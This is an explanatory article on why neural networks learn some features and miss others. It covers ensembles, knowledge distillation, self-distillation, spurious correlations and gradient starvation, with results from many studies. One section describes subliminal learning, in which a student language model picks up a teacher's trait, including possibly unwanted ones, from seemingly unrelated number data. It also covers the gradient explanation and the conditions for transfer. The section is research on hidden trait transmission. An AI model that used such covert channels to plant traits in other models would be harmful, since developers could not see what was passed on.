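*No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (Ruben, Tong and colleagues, 2024) proves that, when the penalty on large coefficients is tuned for each model, dividing a fixed number of random features among more models never lowers the expected error, and raises it in all but trivial cases. Averaging K models divides their variance by K, but giving all the features to one model, and adjusting the penalty to keep its systematic error the same, reduces the variance even more. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, dividing the features increased the error only slightly until each model had fewer features than training examples.

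A network with fixed features behaves like a random-feature model, so Ruben and colleagues attribute any case in which an ensemble beats a single network of the same total size to feature learning. This inference holds only if the single network is properly tuned. Yang and colleagues found in simulations that ensembles of random-feature models beat wider single models at large compute budgets, even though no features were learned. They had widened the single models towards N = P, where the variance grows most late in training. A similar effect could explain their language-model comparison without weight decay. Kim and colleagues tuned their single models carefully, so their results are better evidence that ensembles have an advantage beyond their size, although the limits they report are extrapolations.

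The size of the ensemble's members also matters. Kim and colleagues estimated that even an infinite ensemble of 150-million-parameter models would do worse than the limit for single models, whereas ensembles of 300-million-parameter models did better. If every member is too small to learn something, averaging cannot make up for it. *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget* (2020) similarly reports that several thinner networks beat one wide network only if the total memory budget is large enough.

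Limited data also favour ensembles, because a single model that trains repeatedly on the same text eventually overfits. When Vyas and colleagues trained networks mostly on new examples, wide networks with different seeds made nearly the same predictions, which leaves little for averaging to improve. But Hülskamp and colleagues trained networks to make predictions from tables, using practically unlimited artificial data, and found that separately trained networks continued to disagree as the datasets and networks grew. Averaging them still gave better predictions than the average member did, though a single larger network might have done as well.

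Joint training could help distinguish between the two accounts in language models. Researchers could train four models separately and average them, then train the sum of four such models with its own tuned weight decay and stopping time. If averaging only cancels random errors, as in Ruben and colleagues' theory, the sum should do at least as well as the average. If the sum did clearly worse, as with the image networks, that would suggest that separately trained models learn features that jointly trained ones miss.

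## What does a distilled network learn that a directly trained one misses?

Distillation trains one student network to match an ensemble's soft labels, so that the student can be run instead of the whole ensemble. The student can have the same architecture as the ensemble's members and train on the same images, yet it usually classifies new images better than the individual members do. The members already fit every training image, so the soft labels must contain useful information that the hard labels lack. Researchers call this information dark knowledge.

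### How a faint resemblance teaches a missing feature

Allen-Zhu and Li explain dark knowledge with the multi-view theory. In the example of cars and cats, suppose a photograph shows a car with wheels and headlights, and one headlight looks faintly like a cat's eye. A network that detects wheels and ears gives "car" a score of 1 and "cat" a score of 0. In a large ensemble, about half the networks detect eyes, and each gives "cat" a score of 0.1, so the ensemble's average scores are 1 and 0.05. Allen-Zhu and Li double these scores, giving (2, 0) for the single network and (2, 0.1) for the ensemble.

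Trained networks often produce much larger scores, which hides this difference. With scores of 20 and 1, the ensemble gives "cat" a probability of about six in a billion, and with scores of 20 and 0, the single network gives it about two in a billion. Distillation therefore divides the scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. With a temperature of 10, the ensemble's probability for "cat" is 13.0% and the single network's is 11.9%.

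When the single network is trained as the student, the gradient for each class's score is proportional to the student's probability minus the target probability. The soft label's target of 13.0% for "cat" is higher than the student's probability, so training raises the student's "cat" score on this photograph. The hard label sets the target to zero, so training on it could only lower that score.

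The student can match the soft label by learning to detect eyes. If half of the 500 car images contain a trace of an eye and the other half a trace of an ear, 250 car images train the student to detect eyes. With hard labels, only the 50 cat images without visible ears did this, and they were too few. Once the student detects eyes, it can recognise new cats whose ears are hidden, so the soft labels on car images help it to recognise cats.

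Allen-Zhu and Li proved that this works for the same kind of data and network as in their earlier theorems. A directly trained network misclassifies about 0.5μ of new images, where μ is the share of single-view images. A student distilled from the ensemble almost certainly misclassifies at most 0.01μ, or 0.001μ in the formal version of the theorem. The student must therefore have learned both features of nearly every class.

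In the proof, the student trains on hard and soft labels together, with a much larger learning rate for the soft ones. Allen-Zhu and Li also cap large scores and use only the part of the soft-label gradient that raises scores, which makes the training easier to analyse.

### How much of the ensemble's gain image networks keep

The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-100 for some of Allen-Zhu and Li's networks. The last row shows a linearised network, whose features cannot change.

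| Model | Trained directly | Ensemble of ten | Distilled from the ensemble | Self-distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.4% | 81.1% | 79.0% | 78.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 71.7% | 76.9% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| ResNet-28-10 | 81.5% | 84.7% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| Linearised ResNet-10-4 | 31.9% (best of ten) | 38.3% | 31.4% | 27.6% |

The ResNet-28-2 student kept 56% of the ensemble's gain. Across the six ResNets that Allen-Zhu and Li tested, students kept between 40% and 84%, and the widest networks kept the most. The theorem predicts that a student will keep nearly all of the gain, so real students probably miss some of the ensemble's features or use them less well.

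The linearised student gained nothing from its teacher because it can only recombine the features that its own random weights provide, so it cannot acquire the different features of the ensemble's members. On CIFAR-10, distillation lowered the accuracy of most fixed-feature models and never raised it by more than 0.6 percentage points. Distilling an ensemble successfully therefore seems to require a student that can learn new features.

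Allen-Zhu and Li also trained ten students of the same ensemble with different seeds and averaged them. If each student has already learned all the features, averaging should add little. For ResNet-28-2, averaging raised accuracy from 78.9% to 80.4%, a gain of 1.4 points, compared with 4.8 points for directly trained networks. This was still below the original ensemble's 81.1%. In three of the six architectures, the averaged students beat the ensemble by less than 0.2 points.

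The smaller gain from averaging the students fits the multi-view theory, but a simpler explanation also predicts it. All ten students are trained to match the ensemble's outputs, and each deviates from them differently. Averaging cancels some of these deviations, so the students' combined accuracy should move closer to the ensemble's, but there is no reason to expect it to go higher.

### Self-distillation as an ensemble of two

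In self-distillation, the teacher is a single network with the same architecture as the student, trained on the same data. The student is still usually more accurate than the teacher.

According to Allen-Zhu and Li, the teacher and student act as an ensemble of two networks. They start from different random weights, and chance determines which of a class's two features each one learns. In the proof, both networks first train on hard labels, and then the student continues training to match the teacher. It keeps its own features and learns the teacher's from the soft labels. A feature stays missing only if both networks missed it, which happens a quarter of the time. The error therefore falls from about 0.5μ to about 0.25μ, and the theorem guarantees at most 0.26μ.

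This calculation assumes that the two features are about equally strong, so that a network learns each one half the time. If each network instead learned one particular feature 90% of the time, both would miss the other feature 81% of the time, and the error would fall only to 0.41μ.

In practice, the student usually starts from new random weights and learns from the teacher throughout its training. Allen-Zhu and Li found that both procedures lead to almost the same accuracy. Under their theory, self-distillation should improve accuracy about half as much as distilling a large ensemble, because it removes 0.25μ of the error instead of nearly 0.5μ. In their six ResNets on CIFAR-100, the improvement from self-distillation was 66% to 93% as large as that from distilling an ensemble. Some of the improvement may therefore come from something other than the teacher's features.

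Repeating the procedure is a further test. If every new student added its own features to the inherited ones, the error would keep halving, to μ/8 after two rounds and μ/16 after three. Allen-Zhu and Li noted that later rounds added very little. Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022) examined this more closely in *Revisiting Self-Distillation*, testing two architectures and three ways of weighting hard and soft labels on CIFAR-10, with and without strong data augmentation.

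The first round of distillation improved on the teacher in 11 of the 12 settings, but the second round did worse than the first in nine. In one setting, accuracy went from 95.57% for the teacher to 95.80%, 95.58% and 95.62% over three rounds. These differences are hardly larger than the variation between runs, so a small second gain could easily have gone undetected. But a student that inherits all its teacher's features should not fall back to the accuracy of the original teacher, as several did.

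Two of their other results fit the multi-view theory better. Students became more accurate as the teacher ensemble grew from two to nine networks, although they never matched the ensemble. Averaging a teacher with its successive students worked less well than averaging independently trained networks. If students learn their teachers' features, a teacher and its students should have fewer different features to combine.

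### Does self-distillation act as a regulariser?

Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett proposed a different explanation of self-distillation in 2020. As Pham and colleagues summarise it, the model fits the training answers under a penalty on complicated solutions, and each round of self-distillation further limits how many basic patterns the solution can use.

Ridge regression with a fixed penalty shows the effect. Suppose the penalty leaves the first model with 90% of a strong pattern in the training answers and 50% of a weak one. A second model, fitted to the first model's outputs with the same penalty, retains 81% of the strong pattern and 25% of the weak one, and a third retains 73% and 12.5%. If the weak pattern is mostly noise, the first few rounds improve predictions. Too many rounds also remove useful patterns, so accuracy should rise and then fall.

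This prediction matches the results of the repeated rounds on CIFAR-10 better than steady improvement does. But the theory assumes squared error and fixed features, whereas image classifiers normally train with cross-entropy and learn their features. Self-distillation also worked worst on fixed-feature models in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. It lowered the accuracy of every such model they tested on CIFAR-100, though it helped some of them on CIFAR-10.

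Pham and colleagues favour a third explanation, that self-distillation leads to flatter minima, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. On CIFAR-10, first-round students had flatter minima than their teachers by two measures of curvature, but the minima got no flatter in later rounds.

However, flatness does not reliably predict accuracy in their results. Students had flatter minima than a network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method designed to find flat minima. But without strong augmentation, that network reached 96.25% accuracy with the ResNet18 architecture, while the best student reached 95.84%. On a dataset of photographed house numbers, the first-round student was more accurate than its teacher even though its minimum was sharper.

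### Distilled language models

Distillation also transfers much of an ensemble's advantage in language models. Kim and colleagues distilled an ensemble of eight models with 300 million parameters each. A single model had a loss of 3.57 and the ensemble had 3.32. A new 300-million-parameter student reached 3.36, which kept 83% of the improvement. The student takes an eighth of the compute to run that the ensemble does. Its loss was also lower than 3.43, the estimated limit for single models trained on the same text, however large they are.

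The method differs from the one in the multi-view theorem. The ensemble generated text without a prompt, and the student trained on a mixture of this text and the original text. The student never received the ensemble's probabilities directly, but it could learn them from how often the ensemble chose each token. The generated text also gave the student new inputs, while the image students in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments trained only on the original images. Part of the gain may therefore come from more varied training data.

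Self-distillation worked in the same way. One 300-million-parameter model generated text, and a student of the same size, trained on that text and the original text, reached a loss of about 3.43. In theory, self-distillation implicitly ensembles two models, so the student should roughly match an ensemble of two. With the settings that suit a single model, the loss of Kim and colleagues' ensembles falls from 3.57 towards 3.34 as members are added, and the remaining gap shrinks roughly as one over the number of members. Two members should therefore reach about 3.46, so the student did at least as well as the theory suggests.

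Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, tested whether self-distillation adds anything that a large ensemble of ordinary models lacks. They averaged increasing numbers of self-distilled models and estimated that the loss would approach 3.32 as the ensemble grew, compared with 3.31 for ordinary models. Self-distillation improved small ensembles, but the advantage disappeared in larger ones.

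The implicit-ensemble account predicts this result. Self-distillation gives each model some features that another model found, but a large ensemble of ordinary models already contains all of those features. The result also fits an account that doesn't involve features, in which self-distillation reduces the random differences between models and barely changes their average prediction. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that self-distillation acts as a regulariser that removes errors common to all the models, because that should lower the limit.

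The same study found that other generated text did lower the limit. When an existing language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, rephrased the training documents, the estimated limit for ensembles fell by at least 0.12. Llama was trained on far more text than the models in the ensemble, so some of this improvement may come from knowledge that those documents don't contain.

### Do students learn fewer features?

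The multi-view theory predicts that a distilled student will have more useful features than a directly trained network, but Kang and Kim seem to have found the opposite. They compared 20 directly trained ResNet-18 networks, 20 ResNet-18 students and 20 ResNet-152 teachers on CIFAR-100, using the interaction tensor, which records which features are active in which images. On average, 71 features were active per image in the directly trained networks, 60 in the students and 59 in the teachers. The students had fewer features that appeared in only a few images, and they used their common features slightly more often.

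These averages count features across each set of 20 networks, not within a single network. The method always takes 50 features from each network and groups similar ones across networks. Kang and Kim counted a feature as active in an image if at least one of the 20 networks activated it. A lower count can therefore mean that the networks agree more, even if each detects as many parts of the image as before.

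Suppose ten directly trained networks detect wheels and ten detect headlights. The group has two active features on an ordinary picture of a car. If distillation teaches all 20 networks to detect both parts, each may respond to them along a single "car" direction. The number of active features would then fall from two to one, although each network detects twice as many parts. So the result doesn't contradict the multi-view theory. To test the theory, researchers could hide all but one part of each object and check whether distilled networks recognise more of these images than directly trained ones do.

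Kang and Kim's data do show that students learn features from their teachers. The students had 170 features in common with the teachers, while directly trained networks with the same architecture as the students had only 96. But each teacher was a single larger network rather than an ensemble, so the comparison cannot show whether students combine features from several networks.

Another experiment by Kang and Kim suggests that soft labels can help without describing individual images. They replaced the teacher with a running record of which classes the network itself confused, and made soft labels from it. On CIFAR-100, the method beat two earlier kinds of self-distillation by 1.2%. These labels show which classes resemble each other, but not which particular car has a headlight that looks like an eye. The mechanism in the multi-view proof relies on such differences between images, so it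 probably doesn't explain this improvement.

### Does distillation only speed up training?

*Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation* (Xie, Schmidt and Duchi, 2026) argues that distillation helps a student reach the same solution as direct training, but faster. Its main theory concerns generalised linear models, such as linear and logistic regression. The teacher uses all the entries of the input and the student uses only some.

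Suppose the teacher correctly gives an example a 70% probability of belonging to a class, while the best possible student, which receives only part of the input, gives it 60%. A hard label is 1 in 70% of cases and 0 in the rest, so the average squared difference between the student's prediction and the label is 0.7 × 0.4² + 0.3 × 0.6² = 0.22. With the teacher's soft label, it is 0.1² = 0.01. The extra 0.21 is the variance of the hard label, which adds noise to every training step.

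Xie and colleagues proved that the distilled and directly trained students converge to the same weights, but that the distilled student's weights vary less around them after many steps. This advantage grows as the labels become more random and vanishes if the input fully determines the label. In a second model, where the student approximates a matrix, distillation speeds up training by removing minor components that the student cannot represent.

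Xie and colleagues also tested the theory on language models. They sorted text by how uncertain a GPT-2 medium model was about the next token, then trained GPT-2 small models on each portion. Distilled models needed fewer steps than directly trained ones to reach the same loss, and the difference was largest on the text where GPT-2 medium was most uncertain. They also cite a 2025 study by Busbridge and colleagues, which found that with enough data, a model distilled from even the best possible teacher does no better than the same model trained directly.

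Faster training cannot fully explain the results on CIFAR-100. The directly trained ResNets had already fitted their training images, and almost every image has one clear label, so there is little label noise to remove. The linear models in the theory also have fixed features and a single best solution, so they cannot settle on one feature and miss another.

The amount of data may reconcile the two accounts. Distillation should matter less with plentiful data under the multi-view theory too, because a network that keeps seeing new images can eventually learn the headlight feature without a teacher.

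### Why distillation helps most when data are scarce

In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) measured how the benefit of distillation depends on the size of the student's dataset. They trained a teacher on all of CIFAR-100 and students on different fractions of it. They also tested label smoothing, which some researchers had argued works for the same reason as distillation. Label smoothing replaces a hard label with one that gives every wrong class the same small probability.

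| Share of the data | Accuracy with hard labels | Gain from label smoothing | Gain from distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4% | 0.5 points | 9.8 points |
| 10% | 35.4% | 0.4 points | 25.5 points |
| 20% | 53.2% | 0.5 points | 16.7 points |
| 40% | 65.7% | 0.6 points | 8.8 points |
| 100% | 74.4% | 0.5 points | 2.1 points |

Label smoothing added about half a point regardless of the amount of data, so it cannot explain most of distillation's benefit. The probabilities the teacher gives to particular wrong classes must matter. Lanzillotta and colleagues also found that the internal features of students trained on small fractions of the data were much closer to the teacher's than those of networks trained on the same images with hard labels.

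The teacher was trained on all the images, so a student trained on 10% of them could benefit indirectly from the other 90%. The large gains therefore do not measure how well distillation recovers features that hard labels leave unused. Only the last row compares students and teachers trained on the same data, which is the setting of the multi-view theorem.

### Students that disagree with their teachers

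As Lanzillotta and colleagues summarise, Stanton and colleagues (2021) and others found that student networks often agree with their teachers on test images less than expected, and that closer agreement doesn't reliably go with better accuracy.

Under the multi-view theory, a self-distilled student must sometimes disagree with its teacher. In the example of cars and cats, the teacher misclassifies 10% of new images and the student 5%, so they must disagree on at least 5%. A student that copied the teacher perfectly would repeat all its errors. When the teacher is an ensemble, both should classify nearly every new image correctly, so they should rarely disagree. Poor agreement would then suggest that the student has missed some of the ensemble's features or learned others.

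*On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation* (Li and He, 2026) derives a related trade-off without referring to features. Under certain statistical conditions, when the teacher has a large generalisation gap, the student's can be much smaller only if the two training processes differ substantially.

In one of Lanzillotta and colleagues' experiments, a student surpassed its teacher. The teacher was a network pretrained on a large image collection, with only its last layer adapted to classify car models. It reached 55.0% accuracy. A student trained on its outputs reached 73.8%, compared with 70.2% for the same network trained on the true labels. On the largest of the six datasets, however, the student did 6.8 percentage points worse than the network trained on true labels.

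### How students pick up traits from unrelated data

In the multi-view theory, the student learns about cats from pictures of cars because some headlights resemble cats' eyes. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered that a student can also acquire a trait from data with no visible connection to that trait, which they called subliminal learning.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a typical experiment. Researchers give a teacher model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats. They ask the teacher to continue sequences of numbers, then fine-tune a student model on its answers. When asked about its favourite animal, the student often names cats, although its fine-tuning data contained only numbers. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1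 models, and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model.

Cloud and colleagues explained it with an argument about gradients. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights θ₀, and the teacher then acquires its trait through a small weight change δ. On any input x, their outputs now differ by about ∇f(x; θ₀)·δ. One step of training the student to match the teacher on inputs x_i changes the student's weights by

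Δ = η Σ_i (∇f(x_i; θ₀)·δ) ∇f(x_i; θ₀).

The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

Δ·δ = η Σ_i (∇f(x_i; θ₀)·δ)².

A sum of squares cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are. If δ was a gradient step that lowered the loss on some task, the student's step also lowers that loss whenever the overlap is positive, even if the student trains only on numbers and the task concerns cats.

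If the student and teacher start from different weights, their gradients differ. The terms in the sum are no longer squares, so some can be negative and cancel others. Cloud and colleagues indeed found no transfer between independently initialised models. The calculation covers only small weight changes and a single step, but *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports evidence that the gradients stay aligned over many steps in networks trained on handwritten digits.

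*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) later traced the trait to a single direction in the teacher's activations. When the researchers removed this direction while the teacher generated its data, the student acquired almost none of the trait. They also added the direction to a model without the instruction, and students trained on that model's output acquired the trait. With a feature defined as a direction in a layer's activations, one feature is enough to transmit the trait.

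*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes that the teacher behaves much like a random network when it generates such data. On this account, the teacher's bias causes small statistical changes in the numbers, and only a student with the same internal structure can recover the bias from them. This would explain why shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the responses destroys the effect. It also implies that teacher and student must share their initial weights.

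*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) contradicts that last claim. In its experiments with language models that had only been pretrained, traits passed between models that differed in initial weights, training text, size and architecture. Swapping the teacher and student could change the result. The effect also occurred without low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers often train in place of the full model, so it is not merely a by-product of using them.

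The gradient argument therefore describes one way traits can pass to a student, but there must be others. Transfer still occurs most consistently when the teacher and student derive from the same model. Choosing a student from a different model family should make the transfer of an unwanted trait less likely, but cannot rule it out.

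## Why do learned features fail when the data change?

The tests described so far mostly used new examples from the same source as the training data. Once in use, a network often receives data from other sources, a change researchers call a distribution shift. A feature that predicted the label during training may no longer do so, and is then called spurious. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) mentions networks that were trained to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on metal tokens that differed between hospitals. These networks could fail on X-rays from a new hospital.

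### A digit joined to a photograph

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) introduced a dataset, MNIST-CIFAR, to test which of two predictive features a network uses. Each image is a handwritten digit above a photograph. In one class the digit is 0 and the photograph shows a car, and in the other the digit is 1 and the photograph shows a truck. The digit identifies the class perfectly, and a network trained on the photographs alone classified 95.4% of new ones correctly.

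Shah and colleagues trained four standard convolutional networks on 50,000 of these images. They then shuffled either the photographs or the digits among the test images, so that the shuffled half no longer matched the label. The networks still separated the classes perfectly when the photographs were shuffled, scoring 1.00, but fell to between 0.50 and 0.52 when the digits were shuffled, where 0.5 is chance. This showed that they had relied on the digit alone. Other pairs of digits and photographs gave the same result.

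Adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered images, made the networks much more resistant to such changes, but they still ignored the photographs. Longer training doesn't seem to help either. In a similar experiment, *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) found no improvement late in training on test images in which the digit was misleading.

Shah and colleagues tested other changes on artificial data of the kind described earlier, with one simple input entry and one or more complex ones. Networks with 2,000 hidden neurons used only the simple entry, even when there were 249 complex ones. Weight decay, dropout and initial weights ten times larger or smaller did not change this. In one version, the simple entry predicted the label correctly for only 95% of examples, while each complex entry did so for all of them. The networks still reached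 only about 95% test accuracy, even after a search over 180 combinations of training settings. However, networks that started from weights already trained on the complex entries continued to use them to some extent.

Ensembles helped only when no feature was simpler than the others. On data with only complex entries, networks with different seeds relied on different entries, and averaging ten networks raised test accuracy from about 75% to roughly 95%. When the researchers added a simple entry that was right 75% of the time, every network relied on it, and single networks and ensembles of three, five and ten all scored 75%. These results fit the multi-view theory, in which chance decides only between features of similar strength.

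### Gradient starvation

Under the multi-view theory, the photograph may go unused because examples that a network already classifies correctly contribute little to the gradient. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) developed a theory for features of different strengths.

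Let y be +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and let f(x) be the network's output. The margin m = y·f(x) is positive when the network is right. The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, is ln(1 + e^(−m)). Each example's gradient contains the factor 1/(1 + e^m), which falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.007 at a margin of 5, as in the example of cars and cats.

Suppose a linear classifier f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has a strong digit feature, x₁ = 3y, and a weaker photograph feature, x₂ = y. Both weights start at zero, and w₁ grows three times as fast as w₂. The margin reaches 5 after about 15 units of time, when w₁ is 1.5 and w₂ is 0.5. The digit then contributes 4.5 to the margin and the photograph 0.5. If a new image combines the digit of one class with the photograph of the other, the classifier at this point predicts the digit's class with 98% confidence. Without the digit,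 w₂ would have reached 2.6 in the same time. Both weights grow very slowly after this, and training ten times as long raises w₂ only to 0.73.

With several layers and small initial weights, the weaker feature falls further behind, as the weaker mode did in the two-layer linear network.

Pezeshki and colleagues proved a form of this effect for a network in the fixed-feature regime that separates two classes and trains with cross-entropy and a little weight decay. If two features of unequal strength partly occur in the same examples, strengthening the stronger one reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The features don't compete if they occur in separate examples, or if a linearised network trains with the squared loss. The effect does serious harm only when the features differ greatly in strength. The strong feature also has to classify nearly all the training examples correctly,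 because the ones it gets wrong keep a large gradient.

The features a network learns can depend on whether a straight line can separate the classes. In a small experiment, Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden neurons on two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly so that a line could just separate the classes, the network used only one. Weight decay, dropout and longer training did not make it use both.

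As a remedy, they replaced weight decay with a penalty on the square of the network's output. In their theory, every training example then ends up with the same margin. Huge margins on the easy examples can no longer make the loss small, so training is pushed more towards features that help with the others.

One test of the penalty used coloured digits. The colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images, and random label errors limited a classifier that used only the shape to 75% accuracy. Ordinary training reached 23.7% test accuracy. Training with the penalty reached 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey digits. With the penalty, the network still learned the colour, but it was less confident about it and also learned the shape. Another test used photographs of faces, and the task was to tell blond from dark hair. Blond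 men made up 0.85% of the training images. The penalty raised accuracy on the worst-classified group from 40.4% to 83.2% but lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%.

These gains may be hard to reproduce in practice. The researchers used the test data to choose the penalty's strength for the coloured digits, and they tuned four constants for the faces. We also shouldn't expect the penalty to work on MNIST-CIFAR, because the digit alone can give every image the same margin.

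Gradient starvation isn't always harmful. If the strong feature still predicts the label in new data, ignoring the weaker ones can protect a network from overfitting.

### Does the optimiser change which features a network uses?

Adam, a widely used optimiser, made no difference to starvation in Pezeshki and colleagues' experiment with points in a plane. It might have been expected to help because it divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient, whereas plain gradient descent takes small steps when the gradient is small. On Shah and colleagues' artificial data, networks relied on the simple entry in all twelve combinations of three optimisers (SGD, Adam and RMSProp, which is similar to Adam) and four activation functions.

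Muon, a newer optimiser, gives weaker directions in the gradient a larger share of each update. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained a network with Muon on MNIST-CIFAR, but the network still didn't use the photographs.

In all these tests, one simple feature was enough to fit the training data. Different optimisers might therefore still lead to different features on data where a network needs several.

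### Is the feature missing or only unused?

A network may fail to use a feature because its hidden layers don't compute it, or because they compute it but the output layer gives it too little weight. The second problem is much easier to fix.

Kirichenko and colleagues looked for unused features in networks trained on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds, and 95% of the 4,795 training birds appear on the matching background. They varied the share of matching backgrounds in the training data, then tested the networks on the usual images and on birds against plain grey. The table gives accuracy on the worst-classified group.

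| Matching backgrounds in training | Usual test images | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained only on birds against their usual backgrounds recognised birds almost as well as the other networks when the background was removed. It had features for the bird, but the background outweighed them. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network's score for an image is roughly the sum of its scores for the bird and the background. If a waterbird contributes +1 and a land background −2, the total is −1 and the network classifies the image as a landbird.

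Last-layer retraining changes these weights. After ordinary training, it freezes every layer except the last and fits a new last layer by logistic regression on a small set of held-out images in which all combinations of bird and background are equally common. The background doesn't predict the label in this set, so the new layer relies mostly on the bird. On standard tests of spurious features, the method matched or beat methods that need much more computation. Minutes of retraining on one graphics processor also made large ImageNet networks less dependent on background and texture. However, developers need to know which feature is spurious and have examples in which it points to the wrong label.

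The Waterbirds networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, so they may have had good features for birds from the start. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from random weights on images that joined a simple digit to a harder digit, a piece of clothing, or a photograph of a car or truck. When the simple digit matched the label in every training image, the networks misclassified every image in the worst group. Logistic regression on their last convolutional features could still recover the harder digit or the clothing with high accuracy, but not the car or truck. When the simple digit matched the label in only 99% of the training images, logistic regression could recover the car or truck too, with accuracy close to that of a network trained without the simple digit.

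On MNIST-CIFAR, where the digit always predicts the label, the learned features seem to lack much of the information about the photograph. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* finds signs that training can even erase this information by removing random features the network had at the start. Whether retraining the last layer works can depend on whether the training data include a few counterexamples, in which the digit doesn't match the label.

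### Features that a single training run leaves out

Last-layer retraining can only use features that the network has already learned. According to Yunis, a 2023 study by Zhang and Bottou showed that a single training run leaves out many useful features. They compared a large network with an ensemble of smaller ones that had about as many weights in total. The two performed similarly on the original task, but the ensemble's features worked much better when they trained a linear classifier on them for a related task.

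Yunis repeated the comparison using ResNet18 networks trained on small ImageNet pictures, and used their features to classify CIFAR-100. One network was four times as wide as the ten ordinary ones and had 181 million weights, compared with about 110 million for the ten combined.

| Source of the features | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| One network four times as wide | 25.1% |
| Ten ordinary networks | 29.8% |
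| Ten networks trained with blocked directions | 30.4% |
| Ten networks trained with a similarity penalty | 35.7% |

The ten ordinary networks beat the wide one, which is four times as wide as each of them, by 4.7 points. Part of the gain may come from giving the linear classifier more numbers per image, since the ten networks together have 2.5 times as many neurons in each layer as the wide one.

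Abe and colleagues found that ensembles have no special advantage on images from other sources, but they tested the networks' own predictions for the original classes. Yunis trained a new classifier for new classes. Features that add little to the original predictions can still be useful for a different task, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

The last two rows of the table come from attempts to make the networks learn different features. In the first method, Yunis trains a network, finds the three strongest input directions of each weight matrix, and prevents the next network from using them. Each repetition blocks more directions. On MNIST-CIFAR, the first network relied entirely on the digit. Later networks increasingly used the photograph, until replacing the photograph with one from the other class caused errors on more than 60% of images. They also classified ordinary test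 images less accurately, because blocking had removed the more reliable feature.

On ImageNet, blocking directions barely helped. The networks were as similar to one another as ordinary ones, probably because they learned the same features along other directions. Yunis therefore penalised similarity directly, using CKA to compare each new network's activations with an earlier network's. The best of several penalty settings gave the 35.7%.

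The similarity penalty did not help language models. Yunis trained small models on simple stories and tested them on Simple English Wikipedia. An ensemble of six had a lower loss on Wikipedia than one model three times as wide, although it did slightly worse on new stories. The ensemble's loss was 7.69 with the penalty and 7.68 without it. The penalty made the models' activations less similar, but not the gradients of their prediction loss. This suggests that the models encoded much the same information in a different form. Penalising similar predictions and giving extra weight to earlier models' errors brought no clear gain either.

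### When more data helps and when it hurts

Collecting more data is the most obvious way to make a network use better features. In Marty and colleagues' compression account, a network switches to a more complex feature once it has enough examples (more than 225 in the earlier illustration).

Switching to the complex feature improves accuracy under distribution shift only if that feature is more reliable. Suppose the simple feature in that illustration is a background colour and the complex one is the shape of the animal, with a total of 100 + 0.1n bits for n examples. A third feature, marks left by particular cameras, takes 1,000 bits to describe and leaves only 0.01 bits of uncertainty per label. The shape gives the smallest total between 225 and 10,000 examples. The network relies on the colour below that range and on the camera marks above it, but the marks are useless for photographs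 from a new camera.

Marty and colleagues tested both switches by training small networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below 5. In one experiment, the digit's shape always indicated the right answer, while its colour did so 75% of the time. Networks trained on few examples used the colour. With more examples, they used the shape, which made them more robust.

In the other experiment, the shape predicted the correct label only 85% of the time. The images came from two sources with opposite colour codes, so the colour was useless unless the network could identify the source. A column of pixels at the edge of each image encoded the source, but the network had to memorise 100 patterns to use it. Networks relied most on the shape when trained on an intermediate amount of data. With more data, they switched to combining the pixel patterns with the colour, a method that would fail on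 images from a new source.

Across many versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The switches were more gradual than the theory assumes, and the tests covered only small fully connected networks on coloured digits. Marty and colleagues measured a feature's complexity by how much data a network needs to learn that feature alone, so their account can predict when one feature will overtake another but doesn't explain why some features are easier for networks to learn.

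The theory also explains why more training images of the same kind would not help on MNIST-CIFAR. The digit already determines the label, so using the photograph as well cannot save any bits. The photograph would become useful only if the training data included examples in which the digit predicts the wrong label.

Experiments with parity features show that the amount of training matters too. A parity feature depends on whether the number of ones among certain hidden bits is odd or even. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) used parities of different lengths, half of whose bits were irrelevant. Longer parities are harder to learn, and random errors make them less predictive. Both fully connected networks and transformers learned to use the more predictive of two competing parities when given at least 80,000 examples, though the transformers also needed more training steps for larger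 datasets. This agrees with the compression account.

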